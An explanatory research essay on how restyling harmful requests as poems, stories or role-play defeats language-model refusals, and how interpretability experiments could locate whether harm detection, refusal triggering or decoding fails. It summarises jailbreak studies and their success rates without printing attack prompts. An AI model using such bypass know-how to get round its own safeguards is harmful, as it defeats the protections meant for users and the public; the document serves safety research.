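# Locating where a safety refusal fails inside a language model when a harmful request is restyled

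## The question and the background it needs

Companies that release large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse requests for help with serious harm. This training works fairly well on requests in plain prose, but less well when the same request is restyled, for instance as a poem or as part of a story. A *stylistic bypass* is a harmful request that a model refuses in plain prose but answers when it is restyled. To measure how often models fail, researchers use the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful prompts that receive an answer judged unsafe.

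Tests from outside the model have documented these bypasses well, but they don't show where in the model's processing the refusal fails. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) leaves for future work whether failures on poetic prompts originate in "semantic routing, safety-layer heuristics, or decoding-time filters". On a plain reading, these phrases describe three possible failures. The model may no longer register the harm once the request is in verse, or it may register the harm but not turn that into a refusal. The third possibility is that the refusal, or an *external filter* (a separate classifier that screens the prompt or the answer), does not hold while the model produces text.

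Bisconti and colleagues found that across 25 models from nine providers, the average rate of unsafe answers rose from 8% for prose requests to 43% for the same requests in verse. They sent each model one prompt and judged its one answer, without examining the model's internals. They suggest possible mechanisms, such as verse disrupting the pattern-matching that safeguards rely on, but they list as a limitation that they have not identified what drives the effect inside the models. They also did not assess filtering that a company places after the model, so the experiment did not cover part of their three-way question.

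Bisconti and colleagues also observed that, within several model families, the smaller models gave fewer unsafe answers to the poems than the larger ones. They suggest that the smaller models may have failed to understand the request behind the metaphors, or may have defaulted to caution when a prompt looked odd. They cannot choose between these explanations by testing the models from the outside, because either one would produce the same harmless answer.

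The generality of the effect is still disputed. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026), a later outside test by the same group, reports that five other literary and scholarly styles raised the attack success rate from about 4% to 55% across 31 models. By contrast, *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports that each kind of meaning-preserving rewording had small, mostly statistically insignificant effects on the frontier models it covers, and that the significant effects usually made the models safer. Some of the rewritten prompts had also lost part of their harmful intent, so answering them is hardly a failure. Not every rewording defeats every model, so the question of where refusal fails arises only for the models and styles where a bypass occurs.

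### From prompt to answer

Nearly all current chatbots run on a transformer, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer converts each token (a word or fragment of a word) into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer reads a token's vector and adds to it, and this running vector is called the *residual stream*. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likens it to an information highway running from input to output.

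Each layer makes two additions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the step as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream as it enters layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention has added its output. The formula omits a rescaling step. Applying the formula from the first layer to the last gives a final state equal to the original token vectors plus everything the layers have added. This sum makes it feasible to search for where a refusal fails, because researchers can ask how much a single component contributed to the total.

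*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) distinguishes the two additions by the positions they can use. Attention moves information between positions in the text and can draw on all preceding ones, while the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, operates only on the current one. For each position, an attention "head" computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, then adds a mixture of the information there to the stream, in proportion to the weights. Roughly speaking, the MLP then transforms the information that attention has gathered.

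After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the computation again for the next one.

The model chooses the first token of its answer from the vector at the last position of the prompt, but the words of the request come earlier. Whatever the layers have computed about harmfulness at those earlier positions can affect the first token only if attention carries it to the last position. The model repeats this process for every token of the answer, with its own previous tokens added to the input, so a refusal that looks settled at the first token can still turn into compliance later.

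The last position usually holds a special token added by the chat software rather than a word the user typed. The software wraps each message in a *chat template*, special tokens that mark where a turn begins and ends and whether it belongs to the user or the assistant. The template tokens that the model reads just before it writes its first word are the *assistant start*. They carry no content of their own, but the model reads them after the whole request, so they are a natural place to look for a decision.

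Template tokens can also affect safety measurements. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) studies models that became less safe after learning from the outputs of other models. It compares the usual template with a non-chat format, then removes the turn boundaries, the role markers and finally all the template tokens. Safety fell in every format, but by different amounts. An attack success rate therefore depends on the template as well as the model, and the same caution applies to any measurement taken at the assistant start.

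Researchers often assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors, and we need this idea to say precisely where a refusal fails. If $\phi$ is the direction for some concept and $h$ is the residual stream at some position, then the projection $\phi^\top h$ measures roughly how strongly the concept is present there, and adding a multiple of $\phi$ to $h$ should push the output towards it. Much of the work on refusal depends on this assumption, which Barez and colleagues treat as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples.

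### How a model learns to refuse

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which doesn't teach it to decline requests as an assistant should. Refusals come from post-training, the shorter stage that turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers may show the model examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), reward the answers that people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback), or have it follow a written set of principles (constitutional training). *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) points out that all these methods expose the model to prompts and responses with some signal of which behaviour the developers prefer.

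Post-training adjusts weights that the model also uses for grammar, arithmetic and everything else. It does not add an explicit rule or a separate safety module. The "safety layer" in the question from 2025 is therefore a hypothesis about what training has produced, and researchers would have to find such a layer before describing how it behaves.

A refusal often opens with a stock phrase. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) lists "I cannot", "I apologize" and "I am unable" as typical openings, and its experiments on models of that period suggest that these openings help prevent harmful answers. Even models without safety training produced fewer harmful answers when the researchers started the answer with a refusal phrase. The experiments also showed that safety training had changed the models' token probabilities mostly at the first few tokens of the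 answer. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) pursues the same idea by comparing the safety-trained and base versions of Qwen2.5-7B and ranking the tokens on which their confidence differs most when the question is harmful.

A refusal often includes a reason after its opening. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits the refusals used in training into a refusal statement and a rationale, and varies the statement across 15 phrasings while keeping the rationale fixed. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have come to apologise less over the years when they refuse, so a researcher who identifies refusals by their apologies will miss many recent ones.

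An answer can also be classed as safe without being a refusal. Among the sample answers that Bisconti and colleagues classed as safe, one declines outright, while another only remarks that the poem describes a complex process through metaphor, then discusses structured systems in general. The second answer doesn't help with the harmful request, but it isn't evidence that the model noticed any harm.

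### Reading internal states and changing them

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as harmfulness, from a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text). A successful probe shows that those activations contain information about the property, but not that the model uses it.

In an intervention, researchers change a model's internal state and observe what happens to the output. They can do this by *steering*, which adds a chosen direction to the activations, or by *activation patching*, which replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. If the output changes, the state has some causal influence on it. However, Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that successfully steers refusal may not be the only way the model represents refusal.

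Both techniques require access to a model's internals. Outside researchers can therefore apply them to open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, but generally not to the closed models of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many of the 25 models in the poetry study are closed.

### Two accounts of why jailbreaks work

A stylistic bypass is one kind of *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to do what its training was meant to prevent. The standard explanation of jailbreaks comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). *Jailbroken* proposed two ways safety training fails and tested them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, all long since superseded.

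In *mismatched generalisation*, a model can handle kinds of input that its safety training does not cover. Pretraining uses far more text, and more varied text, than post-training, so a model can understand a form of input in which it has never had to refuse anything. The clearest example at the time was text in a computer encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not understand encoded requests, while GPT-4's ability to follow them also made it vulnerable, and it sometimes answered harmful ones.

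The other account, *competing objectives*, is that developers train one model to predict text, follow instructions and stay safe, and a prompt can set these goals against each other. Wei and colleagues studied prompts that restrict the form of the answer in ways that rule out the usual refusals. They argued that following such instructions makes the words that normally begin a refusal less likely, and that once the answer has opened another way, pretraining makes the model more likely to continue than to reverse abruptly. When they inverted the restrictions, GPT-4's rate of harmful answers on their 32 test prompts fell from 25% to zero, which suggests that the effect came from the content of the instructions rather than their mere presence.

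Verse seems to fit the first account quite well, since poems are plentiful in pretraining data and presumably rare in safety training. But neither account specifies where in the network the refusal fails. Wei and colleagues trace both failures to "the level of data and training", which concerns how a model acquired the weakness. A model that rarely met harmful poems in post-training might fail to detect the harm in a new one, or it might detect the harm but have no learned link from there to a refusal. Mismatched generalisation describes both cases. Competing objectives is almost as imprecise, because the pull towards answering could prevail before the first word or several sentences into the response.

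The evidence available in 2023 could not narrow this down. Because the models were closed, Wei and colleagues had only what they called indirect confirmation of their two hypotheses, and they left it to others to find out whether the effects of safety training could be interpreted mechanistically. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described these two hypotheses together as a prominent hypothesis, and the specific reasons for failure as insufficiently understood.

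### A narrower hypothesis about attention

In January 2026, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, who also ran the poetry study, made a more specific proposal in *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*. They report that harmful requests set in short fiction and presented as a literary analysis task drew unsafe answers 71% of the time across 26 models. They think verse works mainly through mismatched generalisation, and that the tales also bring in competing objectives because the analysis looks like a legitimate task. They concede that both processes probably operate in both kinds of prompt. The proposal remains an interpretation of the success rates, because they took no measurements inside the models.

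Bisconti and colleagues expect that a model may distribute its attention substantially differently over a harmful request in verse or fiction than over an ordinary attack with the same intent. They begin with the model's components partly because the alternative, searching for concepts in its internal space, is harder for a group with limited resources. They acknowledge that a single attention head may respond to several unrelated features, and that attention patterns can mislead as explanations of behaviour. But they point to work on hallucination (the production of false statements), where attention patterns have helped to detect errors despite these problems.

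This is a smaller question than the one from November 2025. Verse differs from prose in line breaks, vocabulary and length, so attention would presumably also differ between a harmless poem and a harmless paragraph. That would confirm that the model processes the two forms differently, but not that the difference has anything to do with refusal. To test that, researchers would have to compare poems that the model answers with poems that it refuses. Sorokoletova and colleagues later did so in one open-weight model and found that attention separated verse from prose far better than it separated unsafe answers from safe ones.

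## What each of the three explanations predicts

Bisconti and colleagues did not define the three phrases in their question, so to test the explanations, researchers need working definitions that lead to different measurements. No transformer has a module called a semantic router, a safety heuristic or a decoding filter. Mixture-of-experts models do have a router, which sends each token through a few of many specialised sub-networks, but nobody designed it to tell a literary task from a dangerous one.

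In *missed harm*, the model processes the request as a literary task and does not detect the harm. In *untriggered refusal*, the model detects the harm, but this doesn't lead to a refusal by the time the answer begins. In *lost refusal*, a refusal is under way when the answer begins but changes to compliance as the software picks tokens. "Decoding-time filters" could also refer to an external filter, whose failure to catch the text is a *filter miss*. The original question combines lost refusals with filter misses, but they happen in different programs and need different repairs, so it makes sense to test for them separately.

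The word "routing" can be confusing here. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) distinguishes detection, routing and output, based on how nine open-weight models handle politically sensitive questions about China. Frank uses "routing" for the learned process that maps a detected concept to a behaviour, such as a direct answer, a refusal or a slanted account. A routing failure in this sense is an untriggered refusal, whereas "semantic routing" in the poetry study seems to mean how the model first classifies the request. Frank calls routing a "functional abstraction" inferred from interventions, rather than a module. The stages defined above are also functional abstractions, and each may span many layers.

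We also need a standard for "registering" harm, because a probe can seem to detect almost any distinction. Frank trained probes to separate 24 politically sensitive prompts from 24 controls, and they reached perfect accuracy at every layer tested. Probes for food versus technology did just as well, and so did probes trained on randomly shuffled labels at nearly every layer. With 48 prompts in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can separate any two groups. On prompts held out of training, accuracy fell to about 50% (chance) for the shuffled labels but stayed between 73% and 100% for the real ones. Researchers can therefore reject missed harm only if a probe separates harmful poems from harmless ones when none of those poems were in its training data.

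### Where the definitions overlap

A model might respond to dangerous words rather than to what a request means. Sorokoletova and colleagues found signs of this when they added or removed one poetic device at a time in 30 pairs of prompts. Adding rhyme to prose requests turned 7 of 30 refusals into unsafe answers, which they attribute to vocabulary because the rhymes had displaced words that typically trigger a refusal. When they tested vocabulary directly, swapping explicit harmful terms between the prose and the poems changed the safety outcomes, but substituting moderately neutral terms did not.

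This result is compatible with two of the explanations. If the model's harm signal depends on dangerous words, a poem without them leaves the signal weak, and the failure is missed harm. If the model still represents the meaning but refuses only when those words appear, the failure is an untriggered refusal. Sorokoletova and colleagues examined only attention patterns inside the model, so they cannot tell which happened.

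The deciding test would measure the harm signal at the request for harmful and harmless requests, each written both with and without dangerous words. If the harm signal depends on the words, the word-based trigger counts as missed harm. If the harm signal depends on the meaning but the refusal signal depends on the words, the trigger counts as untriggered refusal.

Existing results cover part of this design. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, measured harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction and refusal at the last token of the chat template. In Llama 2 (2023), harmless requests that the model wrongly refused had a low harm signal. This supports an older suggestion that superficial wording alone can trigger a refusal. But Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, reports that the same political keyword produced different detection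 scores in Qwen3-8B depending on how the prompt framed it, so the detection signal was not a simple keyword match. Neither result settles the case that matters most for verse, a harmful request with no dangerous words.

The boundary between an untriggered refusal and a lost one is also unclear, because a model may not have settled on a refusal before it starts to write. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied why Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts model for English and the major Indian languages, refuses less reliably in the Indian languages. The model recognized the harm in those languages too, since the harmfulness directions in English and the Indian languages were closely aligned in the middle layers (a cosine of about 0.9, where 1 means identical). Adding the harmfulness direction in a single pass raised the estimated probability of a refusal word at the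 layer where they added it, but the effect had disappeared by the last layer. When they added it at every step of generation, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had been answering, and only 4% of harmless ones.

A researcher who looked only at the assistant start would probably call this an untriggered refusal. But if the refusal normally forms during generation, the failure could also happen then. Sarvam-30B is a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, so its first token opens the thinking and would rarely be a refusal. For such a model, researchers should check whether the first token of the final answer is a refusal. Kompella and Mahajan did not test their claims about generation in a second model, so we don't know how widely the pattern holds.

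### Predictions for each measurement

The table shows what each explanation predicts if it alone accounts for the failure. In the first three, the model itself refuses the plain request, and "normal" means close to the reading for that request. In a filter miss, the model would answer both the plain and the restyled request, and the external filter stops only the plain one.

| Measurement on the restyled request | Missed harm | Untriggered refusal | Lost refusal | Filter miss |
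|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm signal at the request | Weak | Normal | Normal | Any level |
| Refusal signal at assistant start | Weak | Weak | Normal | Weak in both versions |
| Probability of a refusing first token | Low | Low | High | Low in both versions |
| Restoring the harm signal | Refusal returns | Little change | Little change | No clear prediction |
| Restoring the refusal signal at assistant start | Refusal returns | Refusal returns | Little change unless repeated during generation | Model refuses, but the filter still misses |
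| Switching an external filter on | May block the answer; internal readings stay the same | May block the answer; internal readings stay the same | May block the answer; internal readings stay the same | Blocks the plain version only |

The bottom row does not distinguish between the three internal failures, because an external filter may catch a harmful answer whichever failure produced it. Testing with the filter off is more informative. If the plain request then also gets a harmful answer, the earlier protection came from the filter, and the model had no internal refusal for the restyling to defeat.

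A refusal can fail in two ways. The refusing token may have a high probability, but the software samples another token by chance, so repeated runs of the same prompt will give different outcomes. Or the model may begin to refuse and then comply some sentences later. The first-token probability is then normal, and researchers have to look further into the answer to see the failure.

"Restoring" a signal means returning it to its level in the plain version of the request, not adding as much of it as possible. Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction to harmless requests, and at the most effective layer Llama 3 refused 94% of them. When they added the refusal direction instead, it refused all of them. Adding that much of a signal can cause a refusal whatever the original failure was, so it can't show which explanation is right.

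Every restoration test therefore needs harmless requests as a control. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, shifted models' internal states to undo the effect of a fictional scenario, and the models refused more harmful requests. But refusals of matched harmless requests also rose, by 33.5 percentage points in a Llama model and 87.4 in a Gemma model. Kompella and Mahajan used a second control, a random direction of the same size as their harmfulness direction. The random direction turned about 13% of harmful answers into refusals, so restoring a signal has to have a clearly larger effect than that.

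The word "weak" in the table should also be judged against restyled requests that the model still refuses. Chowdhury and colleagues measured how much of the difference between harmful and harmless requests survives when a role-play surrounds them, on a scale where 1 means as strong as in the plain version. When the role-play defeated the refusal, the score in the later layers of three models was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the assistant start, which is roughly what untriggered refusal predicts. However, when the models still refused, the score at the assistant start was also well below 1, at 0.26 to 0.30. Comparing only plain and restyled prompts would therefore have shown a weakened refusal signal whether or not the refusal failed.

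### Why the earliest abnormal stage matters most

Each stage works on what the previous ones have computed. If the model does not register the harm, nothing triggers a refusal, so the refusal signal will be weak and the first token will be unlikely to begin a refusal. Missed harm therefore produces abnormal readings in the first three rows of the table, although only the first stage has failed. A weak refusal signal is consistent with both missed harm and untriggered refusal, so researchers have to check the harm signal before they can attribute the failure to the step that follows it.

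*How Alignment Routes* shows how researchers could blame a later component for a failure that starts earlier. In Qwen3-8B, an attention head in layer 17 acts as a "gate", which helps start the refusal, and heads in later layers amplify the signal. When Frank disabled the gate, the contribution to refusal fell in five of the six later heads tested. Disabling the gate also affected three of five later heads in Phi-4-mini and two of three in Gemma-2-2B. Yet the Qwen gate adds less than 1% of the refusal signal at the output and ranks 292nd of all 1,152 heads by direct contribution. The amplifiers Frank tested also add less than 1% each, and other components dominate at the output. Researchers who examined only the largest contributors to the output would have missed the gate.

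Frank found the gate by swapping a head's activations between sensitive prompts and matched controls. Putting the control activation into the sensitive prompt tests whether the head is necessary for the effect, and the opposite swap tests whether it is sufficient to produce some of it. The gate passed both tests more clearly than the nine other heads Frank tried, but its effects were small, at 1.1% and 0.3% of the gap between the two kinds of prompt. A component's upstream position also doesn't make it decisive. Phi-4-mini still refused all 30 requests after Frank disabled its gate, and 18 of 30 after an intervention on 26 heads.

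"Upstream" refers to positions in the text as well as to layers. Attention draws only on preceding positions, so words that follow a request cannot change the model's states at the request. In the role-play prompts of Chowdhury and colleagues, the task rules and output instructions come after the request, so they could not have weakened the harm signal at the request, though they may have affected later processing. Zhao and colleagues' measurement at the end of the user's instruction is a useful addition because by then the model has read any instructions that follow the request. Verse changes the words of the request itself, so it can affect the harm signal at either position.

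An early abnormal reading isn't enough to establish the cause, though, because verse changes many internal states that may have nothing to do with refusal. Researchers are looking for the earliest stage where restoring the normal state also brings the later readings and the refusal back to normal.

### Rival explanations to exclude

Restyling may change the request itself. Bisconti and colleagues accept that some "minor semantic drift" is inherent in turning prose into verse. They checked that each poem stayed in its original hazard category and discarded fewer than 1%, but a poem can stay in its category and still request something vaguer or less dangerous. A weak harm signal would then be a correct reading of a less harmful request, but would look just like missed harm. Researchers can test for this by asking people who haven't seen the original to state what the poem requests, and by checking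 whether the model's answer to the poem would satisfy the original request.

Another possibility is that the model doesn't understand the poem. This mainly explains safe answers, since a model that can't follow a request is unlikely to give useful help with it. In the poetry study, GPT-5 gave unsafe answers to 6.1% of the 1,200 converted poems, GPT-5 mini to 3.7% and GPT-5 nano to 1.5%. If the smaller models failed to decode some of the metaphors, their internal states could show a weak harm signal without any bypass. The poems that got safe answers would then include some the model didn't understand as well as some it refused, so comparing them with the poems that got unsafe answers wouldn't isolate refusal. A simple check is to give the model a harmless poem of the same form. If it can't carry out that poem's instruction, it probably can't follow the harmful one either.

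Finally, several stages may weaken together. Sorokoletova and colleagues found that adding or removing a single poetic device changed the safety outcome in only about 16% of cases on average, and they concluded that the effect comes from an accumulation of irregularities. Chowdhury and colleagues found that in role-play prompts, the fictional scenario and the instructions after the request had larger effects together than separately. Both findings concern parts of the prompt, not stages inside the model, so they make it plausible that several stages fail at once but don't prove it.

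If this explanation is right, the harm signal should be somewhat low, and the refusal signal should be lower than the loss of harm signal alone can explain. Restoring the harm signal would bring back only some of the refusals, because the link from harm to refusal would still be weak. If refusal also tends to fail during generation, restoring the refusal signal at the start of the assistant's turn would also bring back only some of them. The earliest abnormal stage would therefore be only part of the cause.

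## Preparing matched prompts and labelling the answers

A harm score for a single poem means little until researchers compare it with scores for other prompts, and a poor choice of prompts can lead them to the wrong explanation. In the basic four-cell design, researchers write each harmful request in plain and restyled form, then do the same for a similar harmless request. A *matched pair* is two prompts that differ only in the property under study. Here some pairs differ only in harm and others only in style.

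The harmless restyled request is the easiest cell to leave out, because nobody worries about a harmless poem. Some invented scores show why the design needs it. Suppose a probe gives these average harm scores:

| | Harmful request | Harmless request | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Verse | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Without the harmless poems, a researcher would see that harmful verse keeps more than half of the original score, and would probably conclude that the model still registers the harm. But harmless poems score 0.9, so most of the 1.1 comes from the verse. The difference between harmful and harmless requests has shrunk by

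$$(2.0 - 0.0) - (1.1 - 0.9) = 1.8$$

which leaves only a tenth of it. The omission can also mislead in the opposite direction. If harmless verse had scored −0.9, the difference would still be 2.0, and the lower score for harmful verse would only reflect a shift that affects all poems.

Researchers should report how well the scores distinguish individual harmful poems from harmless ones, as well as the averages, because an average difference of only 0.2 could still separate the two groups well if the scores hardly varied within each group. They can also check how often the model refuses the harmless poems. If refusal depends on the score itself rather than on the difference, the model should refuse harmless poems at 0.9 almost as often as harmful ones at 1.1.

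Each harmless request should match a particular harmful one. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* reports that rewording led models to give new unsafe answers to 5–13% of harmful requests and to refuse 6–18% of harmless requests that they had previously answered. This suggests that rewording makes behaviour less stable in general, rather than specifically weakening safety. However, the harmless requests came from a separate test set and covered different topics from the harmful ones, so the comparison can't confirm this.

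### Checking the rewrites

The restyled prompt has to make the same request as the original. For the Chinese-language safety benchmark *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) required every rewritten query to preserve the dangerous subject, the action, the target and the direction of the claim, and they reviewed each one. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, a model judged that the intent survived in 92–94% of paraphrases, translations and mixed-language versions, but in only 82% of requests recast as indirect or hypothetical questions. Poems and stories are probably more like the indirect questions. The same model also judged the answers, so independent readers would be a better check.

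The choice of who restyles the requests also matters, because a safety-trained model may refuse to rewrite a harmful request or may soften it. If researchers ask the model under test to do the rewriting, the results will reflect both its skill at rewriting and its safety. It is better to prepare the text in advance and send the same version to every model.

The harmless requests also need checking. In their role-play study, Chowdhury and colleagues wrote each one by hand, keeping the topic, grammatical form and output format of the harmful request. One still asked for something harmful, and another was malformed. Excluding both changed the final test results by at most 0.81 percentage points, but nobody had independently validated the rest.

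Prompt length and vocabulary need controlling because they can predict behaviour by themselves. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts. A classifier that used only surface features, such as word length, word count and the number of sensitive terms, predicted which prompts would receive inconsistent answers with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe could pick up the same features and appear to detect harm.

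In a role-play study, researchers can place the harmful and the harmless request inside identical surrounding text. Verse changes the words of the request itself, so the harmless poem needs instead to have the same form as the harmful one, a similar number of tokens and similar vocabulary, apart from the words that carry the harm. To check the match, researchers can train a classifier on length and word counts alone. If it separates harmful poems from harmless ones, a probe might be using the same cues.

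Differences can also come from the software. In the original role-play measurements, the plain prompts for the Llama and Qwen models included a standard system message, a short instruction placed before the user's text, but the role-play prompts did not. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore measured the combined effect of adding the role-play and removing the system message. The Gemma model had no system message with either prompt and showed a similar internal pattern. This is reassuring for Gemma but doesn't separate the two effects in the other models.

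### Splitting the requests

All four versions of a request should stay in the same split. If the prose version is in the training set and the verse version is in the test set, the probe may detect the topic rather than the harm, even on held-out prompts.

The amount of independent evidence depends on the number of requests, not the number of prompts. Yang and colleagues built 9,415 queries from 269 specific risks, or 35 versions of each. Splitting those queries at random to train a probe would put versions of practically every risk in both the training and test sets.

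Researchers also need to reserve some requests for a final test before any exploratory work, because they make many choices during the study, such as which layer to examine and how strongly to steer. Chowdhury and colleagues used about 25% of their request pairs to make these choices, another 25% to check them and the remaining 50% for the final test. But 230 of the 258 pairs in the final Llama test had already appeared in earlier analyses, which could have influenced where in the model the researchers looked. They therefore describe the final results as a replication at fixed sites rather than an independent test on unused requests.

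### Which requests can show a reversal

A *refusal reversal* occurs when the model refuses the plain request but not its restyled version. Researchers therefore have to exclude any request that the model already answers in plain form. This can remove many requests. In the role-play study, models refused between 41% and 99% of plain requests, depending on the model and the benchmark.

The comparison group is the *retained refusals*, cases where the model refuses both versions. They have the same style as the reversals, so a difference between the two groups is more likely to relate to the failure than to the style.

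A very effective restyling leaves too few refusals to use as a baseline. One role-play scenario reversed 453 of Llama's refusals on AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, and left 4 in place. The least effective of the four scenarios reversed 393 and left 64. An average over only 4 requests is unreliable, so researchers may need a milder restyling or a larger set of requests.

The two groups may also differ in ways unrelated to style. For example, the model may keep refusing the most blatantly harmful requests. Larsen found that prompts with obviously dangerous words received slightly more consistent answers. Before attributing a difference to the restyling, researchers should check that the plain versions of the requests had similar harm scores in both groups.

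### Labelling the answers

An answer that isn't a refusal may still be harmless, so researchers need at least three labels. Chowdhury and colleagues define *refusal* as declining without giving harmful help, and *harmful compliance* as concrete help that materially advances a harmful goal, even if the help is partial or follows a disclaimer. *Other* covers safe discussion, irrelevant text, empty answers and fragments with too little substance. Usable instructions still count as harmful compliance when a fictional character delivers them.

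Without the third label, if a model misread a poem and discussed its imagery, its answer would be labelled not refused and counted as a reversal. Researchers could then wrongly report missed harm. Chowdhury and colleagues included every non-refusal in their reversal groups, so they measured harmful compliance separately.

Researchers also have to decide whether an answer must be accurate to count as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges, counts an attempt to comply as harmful even if the instructions would not work. *Single Canonical Prompts* requires useful content. Counting attempts is better for locating a failed refusal, because a model that gives faulty instructions has still not refused.

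Yang and colleagues label unclear answers "disputed" and leave them out when calculating the rate of unsafe answers. Of their 465 disputed answers, 365 came from two of the 21 kinds of rewriting, both involving encoded text. Leaving out disputed answers can therefore affect the rate for one style much more than another, so researchers should report how many answers were disputed for each style.

### Keywords, model judges and human checks

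The easiest way to label answers is to search for stock phrases. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, a keyword detector classed fewer than 1% of answers as unsafe, while a model judge classed an average of 8–13% as unsafe, depending on the wording. The detector also missed most of the softer refusals. For some of their measurements, Chowdhury and colleagues used a screen that combined refusal phrases, signs of step-by-step instructions and answer length, but they note that such a screen can't establish harmful compliance.

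Most studies now use another language model as a judge, but its errors can depend on the style of the answer. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite 100 answers, half of them unsafe, in other styles. A human annotator gave the storytelling versions the same labels as the originals. Of the 50 unsafe answers, the HarmBench classifier, a widely used judge, missed 6 in the original form and 18 in storytelling form. WildGuard missed 1 of the originals and 6 of the storytelling versions. Llama Guard 3 did not miss more unsafe answers in storytelling form, but the number of safe answers it wrongly flagged rose from 6 to 9.

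The sample was small and the judges date from 2024, but newer judges have related problems. All seven judges that Yang and colleagues tested caught a smaller share of the unsafe answers when the prompts used acrostics, in which the first characters of the lines spell out a hidden phrase. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harm such as violence.

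These errors are particularly damaging in a study of stylistic bypasses. If verse prompts produce verse answers, a judge may miss more harm in answers to restyled prompts than in answers to plain ones. With only safe and unsafe labels, some real reversals would then be counted as retained refusals, and the internal difference between the two groups would look smaller than it is.

Judges can also label harmless answers as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compares four judges with 6,642 human labels and finds that their accuracy is close to chance. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless answers, the HarmBench classifier correctly labelled 45% of one model's answers to direct requests and 58% of another's. But the human annotators labelled only answers that another judge had flagged as harmful. This removed most of the obvious refusals, so the figures don't measure accuracy on an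 ordinary mix of answers.

Several judges agreed almost unanimously on some requests and were wrong, so people need to check some unanimous cases too. Yang and colleagues had experts inspect 20% of the answers on which three model judges agreed, 40% of those with a two-to-one split and 80% of those with three different labels. In a study of verse, researchers should report the agreement between people and judges separately for prose and verse answers, since an overall figure could hide poor agreement on one of them.

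It also helps to show the judge the original plain request instead of the poem, as *Single Canonical Prompts* does, so that the prompt's style can't influence the label. The judge should also see enough of the answer to label it correctly. That study limited answers to 256 tokens, which may have cut some off before any harmful detail appeared.

### Repeating the same prompt

A single answer may not represent how a model usually responds. Suppose a model refuses a request 80% of the time, whether it is written in prose or verse. If researchers sample one answer to each version, the model will refuse the prose version but not the verse version in 16% of cases (0.8 × 0.2), even though the style has no effect.

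The same prompt often gets different labels on different runs. Larsen ran each prompt 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens). Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18–28% of prompts. Even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, the label changed for 5–12% of prompts. Larsen attributes this to small numerical differences in the hardware and to inconsistent judging.

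*Single Canonical Prompts* found no such changes when it repeated 370 plain prompts five times at temperature 0 on two models, although the wording of the answers often varied. It tested different models from Larsen and used a two-way safety label, whereas Larsen also counted changes to and from partial compliance. Researchers should therefore measure the noise level for their own models and labels rather than take it from another study. Larsen recommends one sample at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. Researchers could count a prompt as a reversal only if the model refuses the plain version in nearly all samples and the restyled version in few or none.

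### Why the first token can mislead

Generating and judging whole answers takes a lot of compute, so researchers often look only at the first token. Kumar and Ahuja (2026) did this in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* to evaluate LOCA, a method for finding small internal changes that make a model refuse a jailbreak. They counted a refusal as restored if the answer began with the same token as the model's refusal of the plain request.

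This measure fails when the harmful answer and the refusal begin with the same token. Kumar and Ahuja describe two cases in which both begin with "I". In one, the model first refuses and then gives a second answer that complies. In the other, the "I" is a Roman numeral numbering the first part of the answer. The measure would count both as restored refusals before LOCA had changed anything. LOCA also has little basis for choosing changes in such cases, because it chooses them by how much closer they bring the first-token probabilities to those of the plain request.

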